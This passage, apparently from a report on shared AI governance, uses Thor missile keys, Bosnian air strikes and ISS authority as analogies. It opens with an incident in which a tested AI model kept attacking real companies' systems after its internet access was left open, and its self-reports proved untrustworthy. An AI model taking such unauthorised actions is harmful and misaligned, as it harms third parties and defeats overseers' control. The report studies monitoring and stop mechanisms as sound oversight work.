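Meta's statement was the most direct, blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular and saying that Meta was investigating (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). OpenAI also blamed a misconfiguration in Irregular's testing environment. In a letter about Meta's breach, the Office of Sen. Blunt Rochester (2026) rejected this sort of explanation, calling misconfigurations with testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

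Anthropic spread the blame more widely. It listed precautions that either firm could have taken, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs live, and said it would approach the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is generous and practical, because a developer that blames its contractor has little reason to fix its own part of the problem. Irregular attributed the clash of company names to "human oversight", but added that the real domain was obscure and that new domains appear all the time. Woodward complained that these were three different causes and that only one of them could have caused the clash.

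In July Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training, but by September it had changed its mind. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, adding stronger hints that the systems were real, and the model mostly kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

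Irregular left the connection open, but Anthropic had trained a model that was disposed to use it and keep going, and no change to Irregular's network would have corrected that disposition. If an arrangement assigns all the fault for an incident to one partner, some of the causes will have nobody assigned to fix them.

### What changed afterwards

Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models. Before resuming them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic says it follows the same practices itself.

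| | When the breaches happened | Under Anthropic's August practices |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open, without either firm's knowledge | Off by default, with a check before every evaluation |
| Limits in the prompt | A claim that there was no internet access | Orders that set out targets, permitted actions and network boundaries |
| Monitoring | Mostly a sample of transcripts, after the run | Continuous, during the run |
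| Stopping | Nobody at either firm intervened | The monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise |

The fix in the second row is simple and possibly the cleverest. It replaces "You have no internet access", which the other firm can make false by accident, with "Do not use the internet", an order that stays valid however the other firm has set up the network. Partners who write instructions for a shared model could do the same.

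The practices shift authority towards Anthropic, since a tester that refuses them presumably loses access to the model. But the list includes neither a penalty for breaking them nor a right for Anthropic to inspect the tester's systems. It also does not specify which firm checks the network before an evaluation begins, which would have been useful given these incidents.

Irregular has promised more manual review, an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with the customer. According to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular has also cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new containment process. Woodward objected that the published promises had no dates, named owners or measures an outsider could check.

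### Apple and Google

Apple and Google announced a different kind of arrangement in January 2026. They said in a joint statement that the next generation of Apple's foundation models, the general-purpose models behind Apple Intelligence features and Siri, Apple's assistant, would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system.

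On that description, Apple runs the resulting model, and customers use it as an Apple product. This avoids the gap between Anthropic and Irregular, because one firm writes the instructions, controls the network and can monitor what happens. But the statement leaves out most of what a joint operator would need to know: which company may retrain the Gemini-based model, whether Google can see usage records, and which company is accountable for a fault that began in Google's training and appeared in Siri.

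Google may also have less power to stop the model than Anthropic had in its tests. Under Anthropic's practices, a tester's software sends requests to the model through an API, so Anthropic can cut off the tester's access. If Apple holds its own copy of the weights, Google cannot do this and would need Apple's cooperation to withdraw a faulty model.

### Provider or deployer

These arrangements raise the question of whether the provider, which built the model, or the deployer, which uses it, should have the final say. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026), of the Toronto company Ond Holdings, argues mostly for the deployer. Wang accepts that providers should decide whether a dangerous model is fit for release, because they see its abilities first. But once a bank or hospital uses the model, someone must decide whether it may take a particular action, such as moving customer data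 or changing a live system. The provider knows little about the organisation's contracts, regulators or approval chain, and it will not bear most of the consequences, a problem Wang calls "authority without consequence".

The paper compares the two positions on six criteria, including sensitivity to context, the quality of records and the danger of concentrating power in a few providers. It favours a scheme in which each significant action carries its own record of who reviewed and approved it, whichever company's software carried it out. Such records would have helped answer Casar's question about the logs. The paper's weak point is Wang's account of the opposing position. He presents Amodei's call for mandatory testing, with power to block or reverse a release, as a case for provider authority, but the provider loses authority if an outsider does the testing and blocking.

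Wang gives the final say to the organisation that bears the consequences, but in Irregular's tests the heaviest consequences fell on companies that had never heard of the test and could hardly have held authority over it. Irregular knew, or should have known, whether its network was open, while Anthropic was better placed to recognise that its model's reasoning had gone wrong, so a sound decision required both firms. This suggests that both should have the authority to stop the model, supported by live monitoring, and that the deployer should have the final say only on actions whose effects stay inside its own organisation.

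Rosenbacke and colleagues, though not responding to Wang, say that providers and deployers should each publish who owns a decision, since when, with what measurable results, and whether anyone has ever used or tested the stop mechanism. This is more useful than choosing one firm to have final authority, because a firm can have that authority on paper and no one on duty to use it.

Neither paper helps much when the provider and deployer both know what is happening but want opposite things. That happened in February 2026, when Anthropic insisted on limits to the Pentagon's use of its models and the Pentagon threatened to end a $200 million contract, as Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) reported. A letter published by the watchdog group Common Cause (2026) took a third position, arguing that if the law on surveillance needs to adapt to AI, that is "Congress's job,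 not a decision to be made in a contract negotiation".

Congress did not settle the matter in time. The Congressional Research Service (2026) records that on February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some of them, and that the Defense Department then designated the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic could refuse the terms the Defense Department wanted as a deployer, but the government could punish it for refusing. Anthropic went to court, and by late August, according to MINT Lab (2026), a judge had granted it relief from the designation under one statute, while a second designation under another statute remained in force pending a decision by the appeals court in Washington.

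## Two keys: nuclear missiles in Britain and air strikes in Bosnia

Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court because neither would accept the other's final say over how the military used the models. Britain and the United States had a similar problem with nuclear missiles in the 1950s. They adopted a two-key rule that gave each government a veto over any launch. This departs from unity of command, because the crews answer to two superiors, but contradictory orders do little harm when doing nothing is safe, as it usually is with nuclear missiles. The United Nations and NATO later used the same rule for air strikes in Bosnia, where doing nothing could be the worst choice.

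### The Thor missiles

From 1959 to 1963 the Royal Air Force (RAF) operated up to 60 American Thor missiles from bases in eastern England. Each could carry a 1.44-megaton warhead 1,500 miles. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) reconstructs the arrangement from declassified files and the recollections of RAF officers.

The British government wanted a veto largely for political reasons. The Labour opposition was attacking it for having too little knowledge or control of American nuclear operations on British soil. An American proposal to staff the Thor sites with US servicemen was poorly received in London, according to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*. During the negotiations the government asked for a paragraph that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control", and the word "appear" suggests that it had voters in mind. The Americans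 wanted a veto because the McMahon Act, the US law on atomic energy, required the warheads to stay under American control. The agreement of February 1958 made any launch a joint decision by the two governments.

Orders to fire would have come separately from the US Strategic Air Command and the British Air Ministry. At the launch site, an RAF officer and an American officer each had a physical key. The British key started the launch sequence and the American key armed the warhead, so neither country could have launched an armed missile alone. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the American detachment also kept custody of the warheads and maintained them.

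The two governments first planned to store the warheads away from the missiles, which would have made the American veto very strong. But preparing a missile would then have taken 24 to 57 hours, depending on where the warheads were, and British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a Soviet attack. With the warhead fitted, a launch took 15 minutes. In May 1960 the governments decided to fit the warheads permanently, so the American veto then depended on one key. According to an assessment for the US secretary of state, Christian Herter, the British also had a key and could claim custody of the warhead on the same grounds.

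The American key was less secure than it looked. In 1960 an RAF launch officer armed a Thor by accident when he leaned on the American keyway. Technicians corrected the fault in all the missiles, but another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the two keys was "a game we all played". They seem to have been trying to find the flaws before anyone else did. Twigge and Scott judge that British crews could perhaps have armed the missiles without American consent, but that the Americans could hardly have overridden the British, because only one American took part in a launch and the RAF did everything else. Staffing the system therefore gave Britain the stronger veto, although the two vetoes were equal on paper.

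The keys also controlled only the last step, launching the missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Bomber Command, Sir Kenneth Cross, had 59 of the 60 missiles brought to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. He seems to have been within his powers, although Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had told the head of the air force that he wanted to avoid visible preparations. This gap mattered because the US government was treating the readiness of the Soviet missiles in Cuba as a sign of Moscow's intentions, and Moscow could have read British preparations the same way. Microsoft exploited a similar gap when it tested GPT-4 in India, since a rule about release can leave a partner free to do a good deal short of a full release.

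Britain withdrew the last Thors in August 1963. No crew ever received an order to fire, so Thor shows how two governments can set up a two-key rule and how that rule can weaken, but not what happens when one party urgently wants to act and the other refuses.

### Two keys over Bosnia

The UN had peacekeepers in Bosnia during the war of 1992 to 1995, and in 1993 the Security Council declared six places, including Sarajevo and the small town of Srebrenica, "safe areas". The peacekeepers were too lightly armed to hold off the Bosnian Serb army, so they needed NATO's aircraft to defend these areas effectively. The main source for what followed is the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to General Assembly resolution 53/35* (1999), which draws on classified UN files. Kofi Annan, who issued it as Secretary-General, had run UN peacekeeping for much of the period, and the report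 is unusually frank about the UN's mistakes.

In August 1993 NATO members wanted to be able to bomb when and where NATO chose, but the UN objected because its own people were on the ground in Bosnia. The two organisations agreed that the UN Secretary-General would authorise the first use of air power, and that any air strike would then need the consent of both the UN's Force Commander and the head of NATO's southern command. The UN also insisted on distinguishing air strikes, which could hit distant targets for a political or military purpose, from close air support, which protected peacekeepers under attack.

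NATO saw air power as a way to make the Serbs lift the siege of Sarajevo, while UN officials worried about Serb reprisals against their staff. On May 25, 1995, Yasushi Akashi, the UN Secretary-General's Special Representative in the region, authorised strikes at 4:20 in the afternoon. Thirteen minutes later, NATO informed him that six aircraft had hit two ammunition bunkers. The Serbs responded by shelling the safe areas. After a second round of strikes the next day, they took several hundred UN personnel hostage and handcuffed some of them to possible targets.

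The two-key procedure could therefore work in minutes if both parties wanted it to. But after May, the UN was much less willing to use its key. Akashi told the commander in Bosnia that, for the time being, the safety of UN personnel came before carrying out the mission.

### The requests from Srebrenica

A Dutch battalion was guarding Srebrenica when the Serbs attacked on July 6, 1995. Its requests for air support had to pass through a regional headquarters in Tuzla and the Bosnian headquarters in Sarajevo before reaching the Force Commander and Akashi at the overall headquarters in Zagreb.

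On the first afternoon, after Serb tanks fired on a Dutch observation post, the battalion's commander telephoned to ask for close air support. The headquarters in Tuzla approved the request, but the chief of staff in Sarajevo discouraged it because he thought it did not meet the Force Commander's strict criteria, which allowed air power only as a last resort. On July 7 the weather was bad and there was a lull in the fighting.

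On July 8 the Serbs attacked the post again. The Dutch commander repeated his request, and his superiors in Sarajevo again discouraged it, preferring to withdraw the soldiers. The Serbs took the post that afternoon. The UN's senior leaders were meeting the Secretary-General in Geneva that day and did not discuss the attack, because nobody had told them how serious it was.

They found out on the morning of July 9. An aide told Akashi that Zagreb had received no request for air support, which was true, because Sarajevo had turned down every request. By evening the Serbs were a kilometre from the town and held 30 Dutch soldiers. The UN ordered the Dutch to block the roads into Srebrenica and warned the Serbs that attacking the blocking positions would bring in NATO aircraft. Sarajevo sent Zagreb a written request with a list of targets, and Zagreb kept it as a standing request. But the Dutch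 commander now had his own doubts, because he expected the Serbs to respond to an air attack with artillery that nobody could stop.

On the evening of July 10 Serb infantry advanced on the town. The Dutch fired flares and shot over the soldiers' heads, and their commander asked for air support again. The headquarters in Tuzla and Sarajevo both approved. In Zagreb the Force Commander asked for the pilots to be ready in their cockpits, consulted the Dutch government, and then decided to wait until morning. The aircraft could fly at night, but he was afraid of hitting friendly troops in the dark, and the Dutch commander had sent word that air support would not be useful just then.

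The next morning each level of command was waiting for another. The Dutch sat in their bunkers from about 7:00 expecting massive air strikes, which their commander had promised the town's leaders overnight, while headquarters waited to hear that the Serbs had resumed their attack. The battalion seems to have sent a new request at 7:45. A later request may have been delayed by half an hour because it was incomplete, or on the wrong form, or because the fax lines were down. Meanwhile the aircraft, which had been in the air since 6:00, went back to Italy to refuel. The Serbs attacked again at about 11:00, and Akashi approved close air support at 12:17. He and the Force Commander signed the form that Sarajevo had submitted two days earlier.

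By 2:07 that afternoon a Serb flag was flying over a bakery at the southern end of the town. At about 2:40 two NATO aircraft dropped two bombs. The Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch hostages and shell the crowds of refugees. Akashi called off the aircraft at the Dutch defence minister's request. Over the following days Serb forces murdered thousands of men and boys from Srebrenica. In November 1999 the Red Cross still listed 7,336 people from the town as missing.

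UN officers at various levels had turned down at least three requests, and possibly five. NATO's key was never the obstacle. Participants at a conference of former decision-makers agreed that the cumbersome dual key had hampered an effective response (US Holocaust Memorial Museum, 2015). This criticism is fair, since without the rule NATO could have acted without the UN. But the procedure was more complicated than the term "dual key" suggests, because the UN's key depended on officers at three headquarters, two of which could turn down a request without the nominal keyholder hearing of it.

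### The key changes hands

On July 21 ministers from the countries involved met in London and warned the Serbs that an attack on Goražde, another safe area, would meet a decisive response. NATO then authorised air strikes to defend Goražde for as long as the UN and NATO military commanders jointly thought necessary. On August 1 it extended this authorisation to three more safe areas. Akashi worried that the new terms made strikes almost automatic. The Secretary-General accepted the terms anyway and immediately transferred the authority to approve strikes from the UN's civilian officials to the Force Commander.

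On August 28 a mortar round killed 37 people in and around a Sarajevo market. The Force Commander was away on personal business, so his key had passed to the commander in Bosnia, General Rupert Smith, who favoured a tougher response than his superiors did. Smith hid his intentions from the Serb commander, Ratko Mladić, so that a UN unit could leave Serb-held territory. He waited until it had left, and at about 8:00 that evening he turned the key without consulting his superiors or any of the countries that had supplied troops. UN headquarters in New York learned of it six hours later. The strikes, which began early on August 30 and paused for a time in September, helped to end the war.

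The August campaign still needed two keys, so the two-key rule alone cannot explain the failure in July. Moving the UN's key to a soldier removed some of the levels at which a request could fail. But governments were also now willing to use force, the UN had heavy guns of its own near Sarajevo, and it had spent two months moving its people out of the Serbs' reach. It is therefore hard to say how much the transfer of the key contributed. If the Force Commander had been at his desk that day, the answer might have been slower even under the new rule.

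### The case for the UN's veto

NATO's pilots risked their lives over Bosnia, but most of the people exposed to Serb retaliation were UN peacekeepers on the ground. If NATO had held the only key, the UN would have had no say in whether to risk that retaliation. It is reasonable for the party that will bear the consequences to want a veto, and the hostage-taking in May showed that the danger was real.

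Annan's report gives three further reasons for the UN's reluctance. Officials thought that bombing the Serbs would make the UN a party to the war, which the Security Council had not authorised, and would disrupt aid deliveries. They also feared losing control, because they did not know whether they could turn the key back once they had turned it. The report stands by these concerns but concedes that the UN was wrong to announce repeatedly that it would use air power only as a last resort, since the Serbs took note.

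Smith drew the opposite conclusion from the hostage-taking. According to the National Security Archive, he argued that the Serbs took hostages to prevent air strikes, and that more aggressive action was needed to break the cycle. The UN's caution was sensible if the risk to the peacekeepers was fixed. But if the UN could reduce that risk by moving them, as it did that summer, then it could have protected them without using its veto, and the inhabitants of Srebrenica, who had no say over air strikes, suffered because it didn't.

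### The arithmetic

Invented numbers can illustrate the advantage and disadvantage of adding a second key. Suppose that each keyholder consents to 5% of the actions that should not go ahead and withholds consent from 10% of those that should. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely.

A wrongful action then happens only if both holders make a mistake, which is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, or once in 400 cases instead of once in 20. A needed action goes ahead only if both holders get it right, which is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The other 19% of the time, at least one of them blocks it.

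The arithmetic reverses if either party can act alone, as when each has its own stop button. If each misses a needed stop 10% of the time, both miss it only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But if each raises a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of a needless stop is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 9.75%.

| | One party decides | Both must agree | Either can act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful action, independent errors | 5% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
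| Missed action, independent errors | 10% | 19% | 1% |
| Wrongful action, identical errors | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Missed action, identical errors | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The last two rows cover parties that always make the same mistakes. The second key then makes no difference, because both holders wrongly consent on the same 5% of occasions and miss a needed stop on the same 10%. Even a partial correlation makes joint errors much more likely. If each party errs with probability *p* and the correlation between their errors is *r*, both err with probability *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). For *p* = 5% and *r* = 0.5, this is about 2.6%, ten times the figure for independent errors.

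People who rely on the same information tend to make the same mistakes. On July 10 a Dutch officer mistakenly reported that Bosnian government soldiers had attacked his vehicle. Observers on high ground later saw that a Serb tank was firing, and the officer radioed a correction at 1:00 that afternoon, but the Security Council heard the original version. One of its members asked for the claim to be double-checked, but apparently nobody did. Two AI developers who judge a model from the same set of tests would have the same weakness. To gain much from a second key, they would need to test separately and ideally look for different things.

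Each extra level of approval also raises the chance that a justified request will be refused. A request from Srebrenica needed the consent of Tuzla, Sarajevo, the Force Commander, Akashi and NATO. If each of the five independently refused 10% of justified requests, together they would block 41%.

### Different rules for starting and stopping

Compared with a single decision-maker, a two-key rule cuts wrongful actions by 4.75 percentage points and raises missed actions by 9 points. If the occasions for each kind of error are equally common, the second key is worth having when a wrongful action is more than about 1.9 times as harmful as a missed one (9 ÷ 4.75). A mistaken nuclear launch is easily that much worse than a missed one. At Srebrenica, a mistaken air strike might have led to the deaths of hostages, but a missed one left a whole town undefended, so the case for a second key was much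 weaker.

Releasing a powerful AI model is usually more like the Thor case, because a delay costs the partners money while a bad release may be impossible to undo. That favours requiring two keys for a release. But failing to stop a model when necessary is usually more dangerous than stopping it needlessly, which supports the earlier suggestion that either partner could stop the model but both would have to agree to restart it.

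This argument works well for a chatbot but is harder to sustain for a model that dispatches ambulances. Most of the time, a running system does not need to be stopped. Suppose that the partners each review it 1,000 times and that a stop is justified on 10 of those occasions. One partner in charge would, on average, miss 1 justified stop and make about 50 needless ones. Letting either partner stop the system reduces the missed stops to 0.1 but raises the needless ones to about 97. The extra 47 needless stops prevent 0.9 of a missed one, so the rule is worthwhile only if a missed stop is at least 52 times as harmful as a needless one. That is probably true when a needless stop takes a coding assistant offline for an hour, but it may well not be when one leaves ambulances without directions.

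Requiring both partners to agree on a stop would reduce the needless stops to about 2.5, but they would miss 19% of the stops that were needed, which is alarming if the system might be sending ambulances to the wrong addresses. A better solution is to make false alarms rarer by agreeing on clear triggers in advance. If this cuts each partner's false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% without causing more missed stops, letting either partner stop the system alone is worthwhile as soon as a missed stop is slightly worse than a needless one.

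They can also make the stop itself less harmful. Thor's crews could hold a countdown eight minutes before launch, with the missile upright but empty of fuel, or two minutes before, with the tanks full. An ambulance system could have a similar halfway state in which human dispatchers take over while the model stays loaded but gives no directions. Either partner could order this state immediately, but a full shutdown would need both. For the halfway state to work, the ambulance service would have to keep enough trained dispatchers on duty, even though it may never need them to take over.

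Bosnia also suggests that letting either party stop an operation alone invites threats. On July 11 Akashi could call off the air support, and the Serbs got him to do so by threatening hostages. In August the strikes were to continue until both commanders agreed that the threat to Sarajevo had passed, and Akashi wrote to the Serb leader, Radovan Karadžić, that UN officials were "not in a position to stop those operations". That made threats against the UN much less useful. If either of two developers can stop a model, a government or a blackmailer who wants it off needs to frighten only one of them. But a partner that cannot stop the model alone has the same reason to hesitate before starting it that the UN once had, and for most models that is probably the greater problem.

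## The International Space Station: one flight director and five partner agencies

Under a two-key rule, every partner must approve an action, so one refusal can block it. The partners in the International Space Station instead each keep legal authority over the modules they supplied, while one flight director on the ground runs the station from minute to minute. In July 2021, a newly docked Russian module tested this arrangement when it fired its thrusters as if to pull away while still attached to the station.

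### Separate modules, one station

The station's legal basis is an agreement of January 29, 1998, between the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries that count as one partner. The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) reproduces it. Five space agencies do the work. NASA has a more detailed memorandum with each of the other four, and the agreement takes precedence over these memoranda.

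Zhukov (1999) writes in *Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station* that the negotiators had to choose whether to treat the station as a single object, and they decided against it. Each partner registers its own modules and keeps jurisdiction and control over them, and over its own nationals anywhere on the station. Patent law follows the same boundaries, so an invention made in the Japanese laboratory is legally treated as made in Japan.

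Partners don't always have their modules to themselves. Under NASA's *Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* (1998) with the Russian Space Agency, now Roscosmos, Europe and Japan each keep 51% of the experiment space in their laboratories. NASA gets 46.7% in return for managing the programme and providing resources such as power. Canada, which contributed robotic equipment but no laboratory, gets 2.3%. Russia keeps all the space in its own modules. The partner that supplies a module doesn't always operate it, either. The FGB, an early power and propulsion module, counts as NASA's contribution, but Russia launched it and operates it in orbit.

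### When the agencies disagree

NASA manages the whole programme, makes sure the parts fit together and sets the overall safety requirements with the other agencies' help. Each of the other agencies manages its own modules and writes detailed safety requirements for them, which must be at least as strict as the overall ones. Russia certifies that its modules are safe, and NASA certifies the entire station.

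The agencies make joint decisions through a set of boards. The most senior, the Multilateral Coordination Board, approves the station's yearly plan and settles matters that the lower boards cannot. It aims for consensus, but its chair, who comes from NASA, may decide alone if the members can't agree in time.

An agency that disagrees with the chair can take the dispute to designated officials, then to the heads of the agencies, and finally to the procedures in the governments' agreement. Until the dispute ends, it does not have to carry out the decision on its own modules, although the other agencies can go ahead on theirs. The chair cannot take away a partner's rights under the memorandum or settle political questions, such as whether a proposed use of a module is peaceful.

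Letting a partner keep its own hardware out of a decision it opposes is a better answer to deadlock than a veto, because the other partners can still go ahead. It works less well when they need that hardware. Russia's right to withhold its thrusters, for example, amounts to a veto over any decision that depends on them.

Emergencies have a separate rule because they leave no time for appeals. The agencies agree beforehand on procedures for the emergencies they can foresee. In an unforeseen emergency, they consult one another. If there is no time for that, or they reach no consensus, NASA makes whatever decisions are necessary to protect the station and its crew. This clause gives the other partners no right to hold back. However, NASA must carry out its decisions through procedures the agencies have already agreed on, so the partners have accepted the method even though they could not know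 the decision.

### The flight director and the commander

The partners also wrote a code of conduct for the crew, which the United States publishes in the *Space Flight* part of its Code of Federal Regulations. The code puts one flight director in charge of real-time operations at all times. The commander, who has the highest authority among the astronauts on board, works under the flight director. Both follow the Flight Rules, a set of decisions made before the mission to minimise discussion during it.

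From the top down, the order of precedence is as follows.

| Level | What it decides | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| The governments' agreement, then the agencies' memoranda | Ownership, jurisdiction and each partner's rights | International law |
| Multilateral Coordination Board | Yearly plans and disputes from lower panels | The partners' rights, including the right to hold back on their own modules |
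| Flight director | The running of the station in real time | The Flight Rules and the approved plans |
| Commander | Work, order and safety on board | The flight director's orders and the Flight Rules |
| Other crew members | The tasks and equipment in their charge | The commander's orders |

The commander may, on his or her own authority, change the crew's daily routine to deal with unexpected events, do urgent safety work or conduct critical flight operations. This is sensible because the commander may lose radio contact with the ground. Any question about how the commander used this authority goes to the flight director as soon as practicable. The commander is also "solely accountable" to the flight director for completing the mission, even when another astronaut is in charge of a particular task. The flight director, who is the forum in Bovens's terms, therefore knows whom to hold to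 account.

Any partner's astronaut can be commander, and the agencies agree on the order of succession before each flight. Scientific American's *Sick Astronaut on ISS Forces Early Command Transfer from NASA Crew Member* describes how the American Mike Fincke recently passed command to the Russian Sergey Kud-Sverchkov before a medical evacuation. The change gave Russia no new rights over the station. Two developers could likewise take turns supplying the person on duty, provided the job came with the same powers whoever held it.

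The station has two main control centres. According to NASA's memorandum, the one in Houston provides command and control for the whole station. The one in Moscow commands the Russian modules and takes on station-wide functions that the two agencies agree on. Moscow has its own flight director for the Russian segment, so the station could easily have had two people in charge. NASA's responsibility for coordinating the whole station is meant to prevent that. It gives Houston something like the military's operational control over modules it doesn't own.

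### July 29, 2021

Nauka, a 20-tonne Russian laboratory, launched years late, and Russian controllers had to fix problems with its propulsion system during its eight-day flight to the station. It docked with Zvezda, an older Russian module, at 9:29 a.m. US Eastern time.

Gregory Whitney, the flight director in Houston, had meetings after the docking, so Zebulon Scoville, a colleague who had come to watch from the viewing gallery, agreed to take over the rest of Whitney's shift. In an interview that the NZ Herald reprinted from the New York Times, Scoville recalled that the warning board lit up as soon as he had plugged in. It was 12:34, and the station was losing control of its attitude, its orientation in space. Scoville wondered whether it was a false alarm until he looked at the video monitors and saw thrusters firing.

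Controllers could not turn off Nauka's thrusters because they had not yet established a way to command the module through the station, Scoville explained in posts collected in SpacePolicyOnline's *Russia Blames Software Error For Nauka Misfire That Changed ISS Attitude* (2021). Moscow told Houston that the module could receive direct commands only from a ground station in Russia, and the next pass over Russia was about 70 minutes away. Until then, neither Houston, which was in charge of the station, nor Moscow, which was in charge of Nauka, could command the module.

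Scoville declared a spacecraft emergency, his first in seven years as a flight director. The declaration brought in extra antennas in the United States, but the ground still lost contact with the station twice, once for four minutes and once for seven.

Four heavy gyroscopes normally hold the station steady, but Nauka overpowered them. Control passed to Zvezda's thrusters and then to those of a docked Russian cargo ship, Progress, which had more leverage. Accounts differ on how Zvezda's thrusters came on. Bartels (2021), in *Russia's Nauka module briefly tilts space station with unplanned thruster fire*, reports that the station fired them automatically, while the New York Times article credits the crew. Odyssey (2021), a contractor, says two of its engineers in Houston led the reconfiguration. These versions may describe different steps in the same handover. Meanwhile, ground controllers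 locked the solar arrays in place, and the astronauts locked the radiators that shed the station's heat.

Nauka's thrusters stopped after about 15 minutes. Air & Space Magazine's *What’s Going On With Russia’s Space Program?* attributes this to an empty fuel tank. SpaceNews' *Station loses attitude control after Nauka docking, Starliner launch delayed* reports that Russian controllers turned the thrusters off, but this is hard to reconcile with the 70-minute wait, because its timeline has the station losing attitude control at 12:42 and regaining it at 1:29, only 55 minutes after the firing began. According to Bartels, Russian controllers later sent a command to prevent another firing, and SpaceNews may have confused that command with the thrusters stopping.

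The station recovered after 47 minutes, probably in part because Nauka ran out of fuel. Scoville had all the formal authority he needed, but he could do little with it without a working command link to Nauka. The weak point was the roughly three hours when Nauka was firmly attached to the station but the station's controllers could not command it.

There is no report that Houston and Moscow disagreed that afternoon. Both wanted the station to stop turning, and seven astronauts were on board. The incident is good evidence of how quickly two control centres can work together when they agree, but it did not test NASA's power to settle a disagreement.

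### What the agencies explained

NASA acknowledged the incident the same day. *Space Station Stable After Earlier Unplanned MLM Thruster Firing* (2021) gave 12:45 as the time controllers noticed the firing. Officials told reporters that the station had tilted by 45 degrees, but Scoville soon wrote that this figure was premature. The station had turned about 540 degrees, or one and a half revolutions, before it stopped upside down and turned back. NASA corrected the figure on August 3.

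Roscosmos said nothing during the episode. On July 30 it issued a statement by Vladimir Solovyov, who blamed a brief software failure that had mistakenly triggered a command to fire the engines for withdrawal. Solovyov was both the flight director of the Russian segment and the chief designer at RSC Energia, the company that had built Nauka, so he was well placed to know what had gone wrong but hardly an independent judge of it.

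Gohd (2021), in *NASA, Russia stress that space partnership remains strong after Nauka incident*, quotes NASA as expecting Roscosmos to set up a commission to find the root cause. Carreau, in *NASA, Roscosmos To Assess Nauka Docking Incident*, reported that both agencies were assembling teams of experts. NASA's administrator, Bill Nelson, wrote to the head of Roscosmos to praise his team's "stellar efforts". That may have been good diplomacy, but neither agency appears to have published a full account of how the faulty command got through.

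### An agreement not to sue

If the spin had torn off an American solar array, NASA would probably have had to pay for a new one. Under Article 16 of the agreement in the Government of Canada's act, the partners waive their claims against one another for damage arising from the station's operations. This cross-waiver covers injury, broken equipment, lost revenue and indirect losses. It applies only if the party that caused the damage and the party that suffered it were both taking part in those operations.

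Each partner also has to require its contractors and customers to sign the same waiver and to require it of their own subcontractors. NASA postponed a test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule because of the Nauka incident, and Boeing, as NASA's contractor, probably could not have claimed the cost of the delay from Roscosmos.

The waiver has five exceptions. A partner can still sue its own contractors, and an injured astronaut or the family of one who died can also sue. The waiver doesn't cover wilful misconduct or intellectual property disputes, and a partner that fails to pass the waiver on to its contractors can be sued for the resulting damage. There is no exception for negligence, even gross negligence.

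The waiver was meant to encourage countries to take part. Without it, Canada would have risked having to pay for damage to a station worth about $100 billion in exchange for 2.3% of the room for experiments. A waiver may also make engineers more willing to admit mistakes, since another partner can't use their admissions to win damages, although the thin public record on Nauka gives this idea little support.

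The disadvantage is that a partner no longer pays for the harm it does to the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $5 million test would cut the chance of an accident from 3% to 1%. The accident would do $100 million of damage to the partner's own module and $400 million to everyone else's. The test is worth 2% × $500 million = $10 million to the partners together, so they would want it done. But under the waiver it is worth only 2% × $100 million = $2 million to the partner paying for it, which would skip it if it thought only about money.

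Other pressures partly offset this. A careless partner endangers its own astronauts and modules, and NASA has to certify the whole station as safe. If a partner fails to carry out its operating duties, the others can discuss reducing its share of the station. The right to sue one's own contractor should help too, but it helped Russia less because its contractor, RSC Energia, was part of Roscosmos. None of this shows that the waiver made anyone careless with Nauka, and Russia had good reason to want its long-delayed laboratory to work.

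Two AI developers might want a similar waiver so that one mistake doesn't lead them to sue each other. They could keep more of the incentive for care by making the waiver conditional on each partner having done the testing and monitoring it agreed to. The waiver would not bind third parties harmed by the model.

### Which parts of an AI model can have separate owners

The station's partners can divide responsibility by module because modules have physical boundaries. An engineer can point to the hatch where Russian responsibility ends and American responsibility begins. A and B can't divide a model's weights this way, because training adjusts the weights together and neither half would work alone. Some models use only part of their weights for each word they produce, but those parts were trained to work with the rest and don't correspond to any one developer's contribution.

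If the station's board wants a change and Russia objects, Russia can leave its own modules as they are. Partners who share an AI model lack this protection, because if A retrains the model over B's objection, the whole model changes. Unless the partners are willing to let the model split into two versions, further training needs a decision that binds them both.

The system around the weights is easier to divide. Its main parts are the computers that host the model, the tools it can use (such as a web browser or a payment system), customers' access to it, and the monitoring of what it does.

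| Part | How A and B could divide it | Where the division breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Each runs the model in its own data centre | Each then has a copy of the weights and can run it without the other |
| Tools | Each owns the tools it supplies and can disconnect them | The model may take data from A's tool and misuse it through B's |
| Access | Each admits its own customers | A customer whom A has banned can go to B |
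| Monitoring | Each reads the records from its own systems | Neither sees misuse that is spread across both |

Tools are the part of a shared AI system most like the station's modules. B could let the model use its payment system, keep legal responsibility for that system, and refuse to connect it to a new version of the model. A could still go ahead with the new version elsewhere. Behaviour rules can be only partly divided. Each partner can write its own instructions for its own products, as Microsoft did for Bing Chat, but both sets of instructions build on behaviour that comes from the same training.

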